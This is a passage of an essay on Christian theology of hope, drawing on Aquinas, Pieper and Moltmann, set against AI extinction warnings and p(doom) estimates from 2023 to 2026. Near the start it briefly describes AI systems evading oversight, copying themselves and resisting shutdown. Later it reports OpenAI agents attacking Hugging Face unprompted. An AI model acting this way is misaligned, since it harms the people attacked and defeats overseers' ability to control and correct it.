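# Christian hope and optimism in the face of catastrophic AI risk

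## What hope, optimism and AI extinction risk mean

In Christian theology, hope is a virtue that Paul lists with faith and love. It means relying on God's help to reach eternal life with God. Optimism is the expectation, from evidence or temperament, that things will probably go well. A run of bad news can refute optimism, but many theologians hold that it cannot refute Christian hope in the same way, because that hope rests on God's promises.

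Since 2023, Christians have had to apply this old distinction to artificial intelligence and work out what hope means if the technology could kill every human being, as some of the scientists who built its modern form have warned. A believer can go wrong by despair, which means giving up on a good as unattainable, or by presumption, which means treating the good as already secured. In this debate, presumption mostly takes the form of complacency.

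### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

AI extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all human beings. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe. People could use a very capable AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or they could lose control of an AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. Loss of control becomes harder to prevent if AI systems start building their own successors faster than anyone can check them, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

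On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no estimate of how likely extinction was or when it might happen. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

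On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post and the replies from people inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning an AI far more intelligent than people. His estimate made headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longstanding safety researcher, saw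 a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not name a probability for literal extinction, but thought humanity would need a good deal of luck.

Calls for a slowdown followed within days. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already asked the US government, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, without anyone asking them to. The essay proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then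 coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global agreement, but not a halt to training new models. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, and Hassabis also endorsed the idea. Christians disagreed about how seriously to take the talk of extinction, as Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* found when it canvassed several Christian scientists and ministers.

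People in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe. These figures need careful handling because, as Scribner points out, some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hubinger's figure is the chance that everyone dies within ten years. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome, which could leave survivors. Musk has said about 20%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

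Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. A month later he told the BBC that 10% was a not unreasonable figure and 1% a foolish one, but also that nobody knows how to calculate the probability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see what rules out 1%. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained more bluntly that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research. Hinton answered in October that the number was meant to convey the seriousness of the danger and was not a prediction, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Nobody would get into a car if told it had a one in ten chance of rolling over. On that reading, the percentages are warnings and give little evidence of the true odds, which is a reason not to let anyone's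 hope depend on the difference between 10% and 20%.

### Hope does not need good odds

Most philosophers distinguish hope from optimism, though everyday speech often treats them as the same thing. They usually start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls the "standard account", in which a person hopes for an outcome if she wants it and believes that it is possible but not certain. She can give the outcome any probability above 0 and below 1.

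The definition requires desire so that a gloomy expectation doesn't count as hope, and belief in possibility so that an idle wish, such as wanting to fly by flapping one's arms, doesn't either. It also excludes certainty, since nobody hopes for what she already takes to be settled. R. S. Downie, one of the philosophers who framed the account in the 1960s, explicitly said that people can hope for improbable outcomes, and J. P. Day required only some degree of probability, however small.

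Optimism requires more than hope does. On the encyclopedia's analysis, an optimist wants an outcome and believes that its probability P is above one half, or at least above what the evidence leads other people to believe. A person who puts P between zero and one half can hope without being an optimist. The family of a patient with a 5% chance of recovery, for example, can hope for a cure while accepting those odds. Similarly, even someone who accepted Yampolskiy's 99.99% probability of extinction would leave a one in ten thousand chance that humanity survives, which is enough for hope on the standard account.

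Whether such a hope would be *reasonable* is a separate question. Some philosophers call a hope rational only if the hoped-for outcome has some minimum probability. Others consider what the hope does for the person, such as whether it helps her pursue worthwhile ends.

The standard account doesn't explain why two people can want the same thing and give it the same probability, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Philosophers call this the despair objection, and Chignell reports a near-consensus that desire plus a belief in possibility does not fully capture hope. They agree much less about what to add. Chignell suggests that the difference is attention, with the hopeful person focusing on the outcome as possible and the despairing person focusing on it as improbable. Adrienne Martin thinks the hopeful person also treats the odds as good enough to justify acting, planning and looking forward.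 Ariel Meirav thinks the difference lies in how people regard whatever the outcome depends on, such as nature, fate or God. They hope if they regard it as good and despair if they don't. Meirav's proposal does not easily explain lottery players, who hope without thinking well of luck, but it comes close to how Christian writers talk, since they ground hope in the goodness of God.

### Three people, two forecasts

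Suppose Ruth and Daniel both put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20%. They have read the same essays, trust the same experts and want humanity to survive. Ruth hopes it will. She writes to her member of parliament in favour of slowing AI development and spends some evenings helping a group that campaigns for it. Daniel has given up. He no longer reads about the subject, has stopped saving for old age and thinks Ruth is wasting her evenings. Their friend Clare puts the chance at 1% and does nothing.

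Ruth and Daniel both give humanity an 80% chance of survival, so both are optimists about survival on the more-likely-than-not definition, even though Daniel has given up. As with Hinton's car, a one in five chance of losing everyone is bad enough to demoralize a person who thinks things will probably be fine. Daniel's despair may be less about survival than about making any difference. He sees the 20% as somebody else's roll of the dice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects this picture on the ground that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. An AI executive has an obvious interest in that view, but Daniel would still need an argument against it beyond his 20% estimate.

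If the forecast were much worse, say an 80% chance of extinction, neither of them would be an optimist any longer. Ruth could still hope, since there would be a one in five chance of survival, and she could still go to her meetings.

Clare's case shows a different gap, between forecast and action. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 80 million lives. Most people would not ignore any other hazard of that size. Whether Clare should act depends on how far her action could lower the risk, multiplied by what is at stake, and on what she would have to give up. The starting level of the risk matters only because it limits how much she could remove. If a letter from Clare and a letter from Ruth would each cut the risk by the same minute amount, they have the same reason to write. In a September post that Zeteo reproduces, Drake Thomas,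 a member of Anthropic's technical staff, showed how much he valued a small reduction in risk by offering to give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Clare may have a good reason to stay at home. Perhaps nothing she could do would help. But "it's only 1%" is not a good reason, and if she treats a 99% chance of survival as a certainty, she has moved from a low estimate of the risk to something like presumption.

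A person may also hope sincerely for rescue and do nothing to bring it about, or work hard out of duty against a danger they have no hope of averting. Forecast, hope and action can therefore vary separately, though they affect one another. On the standard account, a person cannot hope for an outcome if they put its probability at exactly 0% or 100%. Action can change the forecast, and so can giving up, since the odds get worse for everybody if enough people reason like Daniel. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

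To know what someone's hope amounts to, then, it is not enough to ask for her p(doom). Four questions do more, and they bring out where Christian writers on hope disagree:

1. What does the person hope for?
2. What does the hope rest on?
3. Would a worse forecast weaken it?
4. What does it lead the person to do?

Ruth, as described so far, hopes that humanity survives, and this hope leads her to campaign. It rests on the evidence that the risk of extinction is below 100%, and on her belief that political pressure can lower it. A worse forecast would weaken her hope, and a forecast of certain extinction would end it.

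### Ultimate hope and hopes within history

Suppose that Ruth is also a Christian. She may then have a second hope, which changes her answers to all four questions. Theologians distinguish hopes within history, for goods in this world such as health, peace and the survival of humanity, from ultimate hope, for what they believe God has promised beyond history, such as the resurrection of the dead and a new creation. Vainio's *Hope*, an entry in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, draws a similar line between this-worldly and otherworldly hope. On Vainio's reading, the object of hope in the New Testament is Christ, the resurrection and the coming of God's kingdom, and earthly wellbeing does not seem to be among its main promises.

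Ultimate hope does not fully fit the standard account. Thomas Aquinas and other Christian authors allow a person to be confident, even certain, of what she hopes for, so long as she does not claim to *know* it. This confidence comes from faith in God and does not depend on the probability of an AI catastrophe. If Ruth's estimate of that probability rose from 20% to 100%, she could no longer hope that humanity survives, but her hope for the resurrection would not change unless she thought that God's promise also guaranteed humanity's survival. Theologians differ on whether it does.

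The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel described something close to this with the example of a sick man. If the man hopes to be well by a certain date, he risks despair when the date passes. His hope is deeper if he sees that not everything is lost even if he is never cured. Marcel called this deeper attitude "I hope", as opposed to "I hope that...", and ultimately tied it to faith in God. Vainio likewise allows that a person can lose hope in the sense of giving up optimism and still keep a more fundamental hope against the evidence.

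The distinction is easy to misuse. A preacher who tells a frightened congregation that nothing can destroy Christian hope means ultimate hope, but a listener may hear a forecast that AI will not kill anyone, which the preacher has no grounds to give. Secular critics worry instead that people whose deepest hope is safe whatever happens in history will not work to change what happens. Christians cannot settle the matter by saying that only the next world counts, because hope in the oldest parts of the Hebrew Bible is mainly for this one. Vainio also describes a lasting tension over which sufferings believers should endure and which they should try to end. Ruth faces this tension in practice. Her ultimate hope may steady her when the forecasts get worse, but whether it also gives her a reason to keep writing to her member of parliament depends on how the two hopes are connected.

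## Hope between despair and presumption, from Aquinas to Pieper

Paul writes in Romans 8:24-25 that nobody hopes for what he already sees, and that those who hope for what they do not see wait for it with patience. The passage is about the suffering of the whole creation, and what they hope for is the redemption of the body. Paul does not point to any sign that his readers' circumstances are improving.

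Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century friar, quotes both verses in his theology textbook, the *Summa Theologiae*. He discusses hope there first as an emotion and later as a virtue that comes from God.

### A good that is hard to get

Aquinas treats hope as an emotion in New Advent's *Question 40. The irascible passions, and first, of hope and despair*, and he gives its object four features. It is good, whereas people fear what is bad. It lies in the future, whereas joy concerns a good that someone already has. It is difficult to obtain, since nobody hopes for a trifle she can have whenever she likes. And it is possible to obtain. When people judge a good impossible, they turn away from it, and Aquinas calls this withdrawal despair, which requires that they wanted the good in the first place.

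The standard account defines hope as a desire for something and a belief that it is possible. Aquinas adds that it must be difficult to attain, which helps to explain Clare, who put the chance of extinction at 1% and did nothing. She wants humanity to survive and thinks it can, but she sees nothing hard about it, so her state of mind is closer to what Aquinas calls security. He argues that security breeds negligence only to the extent that it makes a thing look less difficult, and to that extent it also weakens hope. Hope helps people to act because they pay attention to a difficult goal and keep trying if they believe they can reach it.

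A hopeful mood is poor evidence about the odds of success. Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that the young and the drunk are full of hope because they overlook dangers and their own shortcomings. Experience can give people hope by making them more skilled, or take it away by teaching them that they can't do something.

### Relying on God

A good can be possible for someone through her own power or through another's help. In New Advent's *Question 17. Hope, considered in itself*, Aquinas says hope is a theological virtue when it relies on God's help. He argues that the good hoped for should be proportionate to the helper's power. Because God's infinite power can lead people to an infinite good, they should hope from him for nothing less than himself, which means eternal life. They may also pray for the goods of this life, but only with reference to eternal happiness, and hope regards these goods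 "secondarily".

Aquinas ranks helpers in the same way. A Christian must not treat any creature as the first cause of her happiness, but she may rely on other people as secondary causes. She can therefore rely on regulators or engineers while still relying on God.

Strictly speaking, certainty belongs to the intellect and hope to the will, so this hope gets its certainty from faith, as Aquinas explains in New Advent's *Question 18. The subject of hope*. Faith is certain of God's power and mercy, but a person who hopes may still fail to reach eternal life through her own sin. Protestant reformers thought this left believers with too much doubt, and Vainio quotes the Westminster Confession of 1647, which offers an infallible assurance of salvation. Neither side claimed certainty about how long the human race will last.

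### Two false beliefs about God

In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 English edition), Aquinas says that despair and presumption, the two opposites of hope, both rest on a mistake about God. A person who despairs acts as though God refused to pardon people who repent. She may still have faith, because she can believe that God forgives sinners in general and yet think her own case hopeless. Aquinas considers unbelief and hatred of God worse sins in themselves, but he thinks despair is more dangerous to the person, since people who give up hope also give up doing good. He traces despair mainly to sloth, by which he means a sadness that weighs on the spirit until no good seems within reach.

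Presumption takes two forms. In one, a person attempts something beyond her powers as though she could manage it. Aquinas attributes this to a desire for glory, which is why such a person is drawn to novelties. In the other, she expects from God what God does not give on those terms, such as pardon without repentance. Aquinas holds that she thinks too little of God, because she expects something unworthy of him. He does not think anyone can trust God too much. He also judges presumption less grave than despair, because mercy is more natural to God than punishment.

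### Where the survival of humanity fits

Aquinas does not consider in these questions whether humanity might destroy itself, but his distinctions apply fairly precisely to its survival. While God alone is the principal object of theological hope, humanity's survival can be a secondary object if a believer asks God for it with eternal happiness in view, for instance so that the living have time to repent and people not yet born can come to know God. Survival can also be the object of ordinary human hope, as a difficult good that treaties and careful engineering might secure. Ruth, the Christian who campaigns for slower AI development, can therefore pray for humanity's survival and work for it without contradiction.

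Aquinas says that hope directly concerns one's own good, but that love unites people, so a person can hope for the good of someone she loves as she does for her own. He uses this point to explain how people can hope for each other's eternal life, but it works equally well for their lives on earth. His account of hope can therefore apply to extinction, even though most of what extinction would destroy belongs to other people.

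The certainty of theological hope does not carry over to its secondary objects, the particular things people trust they will obtain. Aquinas says that nobody can rely too much on God's help, but that people can presume they will obtain things beyond their capability or despair of things within it. A believer therefore has to look at the evidence about AI like everybody else.

A Christian who concludes from the evidence that humanity will not survive has not necessarily committed the sin of despair. Aquinas says that a physician does not sin by despairing of a patient's recovery, nor does anyone who despairs of becoming rich. The sin is to stop relying on God for salvation. A Christian who expects extinction can also keep acting. Aquinas observes that soldiers who have despaired of escape fight harder because they still hope to avenge their deaths. She might find a kinder purpose, such as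 looking after the people around her.

The physician is an imperfect model for Daniel, though. Aquinas is describing goods that a person has no natural capacity to obtain, or no claim to. Curing an incurable disease is such a good, but people are choosing to build AI, so Daniel looks more like a man despairing of something he is capable of.

Aquinas's distinction between two kinds of possibility also means that a forecast need not end Ruth's hope. Even if she were certain that no human effort could prevent extinction, she could still ask God for a rescue she had no grounds to predict, unless she also believed that God would refuse. She would be presuming if she counted on that rescue. Expecting God to save humanity while AI companies keep endangering it is close to expecting pardon without repentance.

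### Pieper after Hiroshima

Josef Pieper (1904-1997), a German Catholic philosopher, spent much of his career restating Aquinas for modern readers. In *On Hope* (1935) he describes human beings as travellers who have not yet arrived, and he treats despair and presumption as refusals to keep travelling. In despair a person anticipates that the hope will fail, and in presumption that it will succeed. Jürgen Moltmann later borrowed this pairing. Pieper's version of presumption covers complacency more directly than Aquinas's does, because its central mistake is treating the good as already secured.

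Pieper applied this scheme to the threat of the atomic bomb. *Hope and History* (German 1967, English 1969) opens with Immanuel Kant's argument that the human race cannot keep getting worse for ever, because it would eventually annihilate itself, which Kant considered unthinkable. Pieper grants that Kant had good reasons, since no eighteenth-century weapon could have done it, but says he was wrong about what human beings are capable of. Since Hiroshima, anyone who asks about humanity's future has to allow for total catastrophe.

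Pieper also distrusted attempts to calculate that future. He explains why in a recorded English lecture, Engage Wisdom's *Hope Beyond History's Horizon*. In 1951 he had spoken in Paris on the hope of martyrs, arguing that if a man who is alone, mocked and about to be executed has no hope, it is not worth talking about hope at all. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit scientist, was in the audience and thought the approach defeatist. For Teilhard, the important question was whether humanity was still a young species with its possibilities ahead of it. Pieper replied that science might establish that humanity is young, but not whether a young species will wipe itself out, because that depends on what people freely decide. He said a statistician could have predicted, years in advance, the number of fatal traffic accidents in Danzig for April 1945, but could not have learned from the same statistics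 that by then there would be no traffic and hardly a city.

Pieper's example is a problem for anyone who quotes a p(doom), since there aren't even past cases on which to base an estimate of AI extinction. But it proves less than he wanted. Although human freedom rules out certainty about wars and technologies, people can still judge roughly that one course is more dangerous than another, and they need such judgements to act prudently.

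Pieper bases his own hope on a distinction between everyday hopes and a single fundamental hope, which he took from Herbert Plügge, a professor at the Heidelberg university hospital. Plügge had studied patients who had just learned that they were incurably ill, and people who had tried to kill themselves. He reported that the fundamental hope seemed to appear only after the everyday hopes had collapsed, and that it concerned what a person is, her wholeness, rather than anything she could possess. Pieper adds that this hope can never be disappointed during life, because the waiting lasts as long as life does. A person can still despair of it, by deciding in advance that it will fail.

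This result is weaker than it looks. A hope may be false even if nobody can see it fail before death. Patients facing their own deaths, in a world that will go on without them, are also weak evidence of how people would face the loss of everyone.

There is some evidence that the opposite habit, staking everything on one event, is dangerous. Smith, in an essay also called *Hope and History*, retells Viktor Frankl's memory of a fellow prisoner in the Nazi camps who dreamed that liberation would come on 30 March 1945. It did not come that day, and he died on the 31st, apparently of typhus. Frankl also reports that deaths rose sharply in the week after Christmas 1944, which the camp's chief doctor blamed on prisoners losing their belief that they would be home by Christmas. These are recollections from terrible conditions and cannot establish what killed anyone. Smith concludes that all human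 hopes are empty distractions unless they rest on faith and theological hope. Aquinas does not go that far. He treats ordinary hope as a natural emotion, and his account does not imply that an unbelieving doctor's hope for her patient is false.

### An apocalypse without salvation

Pieper's *The End of Time* (1950) takes the Book of Revelation to foretell a catastrophe within history. In the lecture he describes it as a world tyranny, a false order that political power holds in place, and he expects resurrection and a new heaven and earth beyond it. In his autobiography, which HPR's *A German Philosopher Sees the World* quotes, he recalls that this idea touched a sensitive American nerve when he taught at Notre Dame. But a section of *The End of Time* argues that optimism and pessimism are both inadequate concepts. The commentary *Optimism and Pessimism as Inadequate Categories* interprets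 this to mean that people should ask what is good or evil in a situation before they ask how to feel about it.

An essay in the magazine Comment draws an explanation of modern dread from the same book. On this reading, Western ideas of progress and collapse are parts of the Christian story of the end, separated from the rest of it. The original story included both ruin and redemption and left the outcome to God. Without God, people face either utopia or destruction and believe the outcome depends on them, so the future terrifies them. The essay applies this to AI, comparing a benevolent machine that makes everyone immortal to the return of Christ and tracing talk of an AI "doomsday" to the Last Judgement.

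The vocabulary is plainly borrowed from Christianity, but it is harder to show that the dread is too. That would require, for a start, checking whether people in countries without a Christian past fear nuclear war or AI any less, and the essay makes no such comparison. Pieper himself thought the bomb had given people good reason to be afraid, so the detached story can explain only part of the fear. Perhaps it explains why so many people imagine total triumph or total ruin and little in between. But the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The argument that engineers may lose control of a system more capable than they are depends on facts about such systems.

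Pieper holds that hope survives even if history ends in catastrophe, because the believer never expected history to perfect itself. He denies that this turns her away from the world. In the passage that *Reflections on the End of Time* reproduces, he says her hope makes her "able and willing to act here and now within history". In *Hope and History*, as quoted in Public Discourse (2021), he describes the truly hopeful person as putting less energy into militant campaigns for a planned society than into doing each day whatever is prudent, good and just.

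### Why protect a history that ends badly?

Pieper shows how a believer can keep acting while expecting catastrophe, but it is less clear why she should try to prevent one. If God has foretold a disastrous end, resistance might seem pointless or even disobedient.

Pieper's partial reply is that prophecy gives no timetable and leaves the future unknown. He quotes John Henry Newman's remark that only the event itself supplies the key to a prophecy. Nobody is therefore entitled to identify AI with the foretold catastrophe and let it come. Pieper also reads Revelation as foretelling a final tyranny. A tyranny requires living subjects, so the prophecy gives no particular reason to expect extinction.

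Comment quotes a phrase of his that goes further, about creating order through "prophylactic and curative action", which includes prevention. Yet the essay also names "AI safetyism" as one of the kinds of politics that the apocalypse has infected, and says that Christians believe people do not have the power to end the world. Pieper would agree if that only means that God has the last word, but if it means that AI cannot kill everyone, it is a forecast that is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about Hiroshima. The essay's comparison with hurricanes has a similar gap. It says that people on the coast prepare best when they are sure the storm is coming, but their preparations cannot stop the storm, and with AI the main question is whether people can prevent the disaster.

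Pieper argues against Marxists and other believers in progress that no future society can be an object of hope if it leaves death out, since everyone now hoping for it will be dead before it arrives. The hopeful person, he writes, "wants to receive something that is good". This is a fair reply to anyone who offers a distant utopia as consolation, but it also implies that a dying woman's hope that her grandchildren will grow up makes no sense. Aquinas can explain her hope by her love for them, so Pieper's account is narrower than his on this point.

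He adds that death happens only to individuals, never to a society. But everyone alive will die anyway, and extinction would also mean that nobody comes after them. Even the martyr in Pieper's example dies in a world where other people will remember him and carry on.

Pieper's best answer is that God will perfect this creation rather than replace it, so nothing good in human history will be lost. If so, good work is worth doing even if history ends tomorrow, but this is only indirectly a reason to make history last longer. One could add that a longer history would contain more for God to save, but Pieper does not argue this in the lecture.

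According to Vainio, the philosopher Patrick Shade objects that absolute religious hope in general supplies no practical means of improving the world and may encourage resignation. The first point is true of Pieper's account, because Pieper thinks the deepest hope loses something as soon as people try to picture exactly what they hope for. Ruth cannot learn from such a hope which AI policy to support. But Pieper also asks hopeful people to do what is prudent, and prudence includes working out which policy would help.

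In Aquinas, hope does not have to supply the whole motive for protecting humanity. If it did, the charge of resignation would be harder to dismiss. A person who loves others wants their good for their own sake, and hope keeps her from giving up on it. A doctor who is sure of the resurrection has no less reason to treat patients she cares about. If she did not care about them, her certainty would give her little reason to treat them.

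## Moltmann's theology of hope and the contrast with optimism, from 1964

For Aquinas, hope keeps a person from giving up on a good she already loves. Jürgen Moltmann (1926-2024), a German Protestant theologian, argued in *Theology of Hope* (1964; English translation 1967) that anyone who hopes for what God has promised will also find the present world harder to put up with and will want to change it. Theologians who contrast hope with optimism still draw on him.

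### From the prison camp to Ernst Bloch

Moltmann grew up in a secular family in Hamburg and wanted to study mathematics and physics. In *Stubborn Hope*, a 1993 interview with Christianity Today, he recalls that the army drafted his school class into the city's anti-aircraft batteries when he was 16. In July 1943 a week of air raids set Hamburg on fire, and a bomb tore apart the friend standing next to him. British soldiers captured him in February 1945. In a prison camp in Belgium he saw photographs of Auschwitz and Bergen-Belsen, lost all hope and fell ill. He says many of his comrades just gave up and died.

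Moltmann began to recover when a group of Christians took him in and an army chaplain handed out New Testaments with the Psalms. When he read that Jesus cried out on the cross asking why God had forsaken him, he felt that Jesus had been in his position. *El futuro de la esperanza* (Rojas Contreras, 2025) also points to the Scottish workers and their families who later befriended the prisoners and got them laughing again. These experiences explain why Moltmann never confused hope with a cheerful view of events, though they don't show that his hope is true. "Our optimism may break down," he told the interviewer, but he said that people who keep close to Christ will find their hope reborn.

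In 1960, while on holiday in Switzerland, Moltmann read *The Principle of Hope* by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, and later said he had been too fascinated to notice the mountains. Bloch thought that human beings are always reaching for something that does not yet exist, and that religion is essentially this kind of hope. Moltmann wondered why Christian theologians had neglected a theme so distinctively theirs. According to *Theology as Hope* (Neal, 2006), he had already decided to begin his theology with eschatology, but Bloch gave him much of the vocabulary. He took from Bloch the idea that people should look for God ahead of them rather than above them, the emphasis on what is new, and a description of the biblical God as having "future as his essential nature".

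Bloch's hope was atheistic. Moltmann wanted to add the resurrection to Bloch's hopes for a just society, because such a society would come too late for everyone who had already died. Pieper made much the same complaint about Marxists.

Karl Barth, the leading Protestant theologian of the day, wrote to Moltmann in November 1964 to ask whether the book was anything more than a "baptized" version of Bloch. Moltmann added an appendix on their differences to the third edition, and later said he had wanted to write a theological parallel to Bloch based on the Bible's promises, not to baptize him. Neal shows that the borrowing caused problems. Moltmann says that God's essential nature is future in 1964, love in 1995 and faithfulness in 2000. Faithfulness suits his argument best, because a person can rely on someone faithful, but it is hard to see what relying on "future" would mean.

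### A promise that contradicts experience

Theologians had usually left eschatology to the end of their textbooks, where Moltmann says it was like a loose appendix. He thinks this made it useless to people living before the last day, and argues that Christianity is eschatology from first to last.

Moltmann starts with how people come to know God. Greek philosophers looked for an eternally present, unchanging God by turning away from time. The Israelites knew God through promises of land, descendants and guidance, so they looked for him in what was still to come. Moltmann defines a promise as the announcement of a reality that does not yet exist. If God makes the promise, its fulfilment need not develop out of anything possible at present. When the Israelites settled in Canaan, they had what God had promised their ancestors and could have switched to the local farming gods. Moltmann says they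 stayed with the God of the wilderness because they did not think fulfilment used up the promise, and each fulfilment led them to expect more from him.

In *Towards a Kairos theology*, Van der Westhuizen (2025) adds that God's promise both announces what will happen and makes the present provisional. A prisoner who trusts a promise of release is still in her cell, but she now has a reason to learn a trade. Van der Westhuizen applies the idea to South Africa, where Christians wrote the Kairos Document of 1985 to call the churches to resist apartheid.

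For Christians the decisive promise is the resurrection of Jesus. His crucifixion seemed to show that God had abandoned him, but Christians believe that God then raised him. Moltmann takes this as a promise of resurrection for the dead and a new creation for the whole world. Believers still die, however, and he quotes John Calvin, the sixteenth-century reformer, who observed that Christians hear of a blessed resurrection while decay surrounds them. An ordinary statement is true if it agrees with the facts, but a statement of hope has to contradict the present facts.

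A believer therefore cannot be at ease in the world. "Peace with God means conflict with the world," Moltmann writes. If God raised Jesus in protest against death, someone who hopes in God cannot come to terms with death or with a society that tolerates it. Her hope is for the future of the same earth on which the cross stood, so it does not take her out of the world. Moltmann thus refuses to separate ultimate hope from hopes within history. Ultimate hope should take up people's smaller hopes for justice and a better life, encourage them and give them direction. It should also keep people from mistaking political success for salvation.

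This is one way to connect Ruth's two hopes. She hopes that God will put an end to death, so she cannot be indifferent to a technology that might kill everyone. But this doesn't strictly follow, since someone else could reason that God will undo death anyway, so there is no need to make a fuss about it now. Moltmann's best reply is that hope includes wanting the thing hoped for, and a person who really wants death gone will hate it in the meantime. That seems right about people like Ruth, but it doesn't show whether writing to her member of parliament will do any good.

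The liberation theologian Gustavo Gutiérrez, following Rubem Alves, objected that Moltmann's language was too little rooted in people's actual experience and that his focus on the future evaded present misery. Rojas Contreras considers this an inattentive reading, because Moltmann's hope begins from the cross and the horrors of the war. Moltmann does write about suffering on almost every page, but Neal, who is mostly sympathetic, finds the ethics of the 1964 book elusive. Readers will not learn from it which injustice to fight first, or how.

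### Anticipating the end too early

Moltmann adopts Pieper's pairing of presumption and despair as two ways of anticipating the outcome, and he blames both on impatience. He represents each with a figure from Greek myth. Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, stands for the nineteenth-century thinkers who set out to build the realm of freedom themselves. Sisyphus, who rolls his stone uphill for ever, stands for existentialists such as Albert Camus, who advised people to think clearly and give up hoping. Moltmann respects Sisyphus's honesty but counts him among the despairing because he works without any prospect of fulfilment. On this account, despair can look as mild as boredom or a resigned smile.

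Moltmann is harder on despair than on presumption, although theologians usually describe sin as pride, the wish to be like God. He thinks believers are in more danger from timidity and weariness, and from failing to do good because they assume nothing will change. He even says that presumptuous movements for a better world contain more true hope than sceptical realism does.

Daniel, who has given up on AI, fits this description well. More surprisingly, so does Clare, who expects humanity to survive. Moltmann borrows the phrase "the utopia of the status quo" for people who cling to things as they are and call it realism. Clare lives as though the world will stay roughly as it is, which is a riskier assumption than it seems when AI is changing so fast.

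But Moltmann goes too far when he says that only hope deserves to be called realistic, on the ground that it takes the world's possibilities seriously. People who fear the future also take them seriously, since a world in which everything is still open could end in extinction as well as in justice. That openness gives no more reason for hope than for dread. Moltmann needs God's promise to favor hope, and his argument then rests on the promise rather than on the openness.

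### Two kinds of future

Moltmann's best-known way of putting the contrast uses two Latin words for the future. *Futurum* is what will be, and it grows out of the past and present as a plant grows from a seed. *Adventus* is what is coming, as a visitor comes. It translates *parousia*, the New Testament's word for the arrival of Christ in glory, and gave the season of Advent its name. Neal dates the distinction to 1966 and traces it to the Swiss theologian Emil Brunner. It does not appear in the 1964 book, although later writers often assume it does. Moltmann states it most fully in *The Coming of God* (English 1996).

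The prophets are his main example of *adventus*. After the Babylonians destroyed Jerusalem and its temple in 587 BC, the prophets promised a new exodus, a new covenant and a new temple, though nothing in the situation pointed to a recovery. They said that God would do something new, not that they had spotted a favourable trend.

A forecast can describe only *futurum* because it is based on the present and the past. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20% reasons from what the systems can do now, how quickly they have improved and how companies and governments tend to behave. Moltmann calls this extrapolation and points out that it assumes things will go on working as they have until now. A careful forecaster can widen her range to allow for surprises, such as a sudden breakthrough or an unexpected treaty, but these are still events with ordinary causes. She has no record of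 past new creations from which to estimate the chance of another.

It follows that we can't use forecasts and promises to correct each other. Ruth can't infer from her estimate of the risk whether God will raise the dead, and believing that he will gives her no reason to lower the estimate. Moltmann says the promises can't be used to calculate the future, because God may fulfil them in ways that surprise the people who received them.

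*Futurum* still matters under this distinction. Rojas Contreras reads Moltmann as saying that God's coming supports the futures people can plan and keeps people from giving up when their plans go badly.

Moltmann makes two further claims about *futurum* that are harder to accept. The first is that it offers no special reason for hope, because whatever comes to be will also pass away. He argues against Bloch that the "not yet" must sooner or later become "no longer", and that death defeats Bloch's hopes for history. Yet people reasonably hope for things that will end, such as a happy childhood for their children. The second claim is that a future arising from present tendencies can bring nothing astonishingly new. But ordinary causes often astonish people, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Moltmann is right only if "new" means something beyond the power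 of any created cause, as the resurrection of the dead would be.

*Hope and the Future of Humanity*, a conference abstract from the Evangelical Theological Society, uses Moltmann's pair of terms to criticize both transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, and ecological thinkers, arguing that both make the future depend entirely on present causes. The abstract also reports Kevin Hector's objection that a complete break with the present would be unintelligible, because people cannot say what they are hoping for if nothing in the new creation resembles anything they know. Moltmann had already addressed this problem in *The Coming of God*. He concedes that nobody could say anything about a wholly incomparable future, but replies that God will remake this creation instead of replacing it, just as the risen Christ is the same person who died. This gives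 the hope some content, but only for people who already find the resurrection intelligible.

### Mistaken for the mood of the 1960s

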